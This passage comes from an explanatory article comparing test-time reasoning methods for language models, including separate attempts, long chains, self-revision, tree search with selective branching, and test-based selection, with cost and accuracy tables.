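The separate attempts did better in CountDown, while the long chain did better in Sudoku. The researchers attribute the difference partly to depth. CountDown with four numbers takes three steps, so starting over loses little work, but a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, so starting over discards a lot of good work.

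The training data also weakened the long chain's results in CountDown. The model was trained on records from a search program that solved only 57% of the puzzles, and it learned to search the same way. Making the model larger didn't help, but leaving one intermediate step out of each record raised its performance to about that of the separate attempts.

Reinforcement learning then let the model depart from the records, and it reached nearly 70%, well above the program it had learned from. The same training made the other CountDown model much better on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that further ones added little. Nearly all the puzzles it now solved on its first attempt were ones it had previously solved within 64 attempts.

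These models had at most 144 million parameters, and a program could check every answer exactly, so the results may not carry over to large models or open-ended problems. In addition, the baseline was a set of separate attempts, not Tree of Thoughts.

For large models, the evidence favors separate attempts over self-revision and guided search. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that nobody has shown that off-the-shelf models find better answers by revising earlier ones than by starting over. It also argues that revision often fails because the model keeps returning to the same answers. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that a tree search guided by scores for partial work did no better than picking the best of several complete solutions, although it used more computation. The scores became less reliable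 deeper in the tree.

Yang and colleagues ran current models under spending limits. These are the results on their 60 mathematics problems for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap reasoning model, and for Opus 5.5:

| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, one answer, then self-revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, three answers, then picks one | 52 | $0.176 |
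| Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

The three methods used with Flash had different costs, so this isn't a strict comparison of them. But a single answer from the stronger model beat all three, and cost about 40% less than the most accurate of them. In this test, switching to a better model helped more than adding a procedure around a weaker one.

The comparison does not include tree search or a store of verified conclusions. Nobody seems to have compared a modern long chain of thought with either one on the same problems using the same amount of compute.

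### Branching only at uncertain steps

Chain-in-Tree, the method Li tested on MATH-500, combines a chain with a tree. Most steps in a solution are routine, and generating alternatives to a step such as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 wastes model calls. So before the search branches, a model judges whether the next step needs alternatives. If it doesn't, the program adds the step and moves on.

Li tried two ways of deciding whether to branch. In the simpler one, the model judges from a single proposed step. In the other, the program samples several steps, groups those with the same meaning, and continues without branching if the largest group contains at least half of the sampled steps.

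Suppose a solution has ten steps and an ordinary search generates three candidates at each, or 30 in all. If seven steps are routine, the program needs one candidate for each of those and three for each of the others, which makes 16. The judgements are extra calls, but in practice the saving was much larger than their cost. These are results for the simpler judgement, with 100 questions per test:

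| Model and test | One chain | Tree search | Tree search with chaining | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, grade-school questions | 96% | 98% | 97% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 79% | 87% | 86% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH-500, judged by Qwen3-32B | 34% | 39% | 36% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH-500, judged by itself | 34% | 39% | 27% | 69% |

Li summarizes the saving as 75–85%, but it was smaller in several settings, as the third and fourth rows show. With Qwen3-32B, most of the branching in the original search was evidently unnecessary. The weak judge probably treated difficult steps as routine, so the search continued down wrong paths and did worse than a plain chain. (With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance.)

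### What an outside program still does

A model can now do much of its own exploring, but an independent check is still valuable. Yang and colleagues had five models each write three programs per task for 100 tasks, then compared ways of choosing which one to submit. When the model chose, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Running the programs on the example tests that came with each task and submitting the one that passed the most gave 453 correct submissions and cost 12–49% less.

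Most of that gap arose because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available candidate in those cases would have raised its total from 376 to 437. Choosing by test results accounts for the remaining 16 submissions. On mathematics, where there were no tests to run, the model's choices (with the same fallback) were right 186 times out of 292, and a simple vote was right 182 times.

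Their formula for self-revision shows why checking gets harder as models improve. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision changes accuracy by

(1 − p) · r − p · d

If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it raises accuracy only when the model was right less than 80% of the time before revising. If the model was right 95% of the time, revision would lower accuracy by almost four points. If an exact checker prevents changes to right answers, revision cannot lower accuracy.

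Parallel work also needs a program outside the chain. A model writes a chain one token after another, so a chain eight times as long takes at least eight times as long to write, while eight separate chains can run at once. But separate chains repeat each other's work, which is also a weakness of tree search. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) describes a system in which parallel chains share short intermediate findings through a common pool, with duplicates removed. This is accumulation with long chains in place of single steps, and false findings pose the same risk.

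Long tasks eventually run out of context. Yang and colleagues had to leave three of their five cheap models out of the self-revision test because context limits of about 131,000 to 203,000 tokens left no room for a full-length critique after a full-length answer. Work that continues for hours or days needs a program that saves results and starts new chains from them, as formal proof agents do with lemmas. Each new chain starts without the old one's dead ends, but also without any useful observations the program didn't save.
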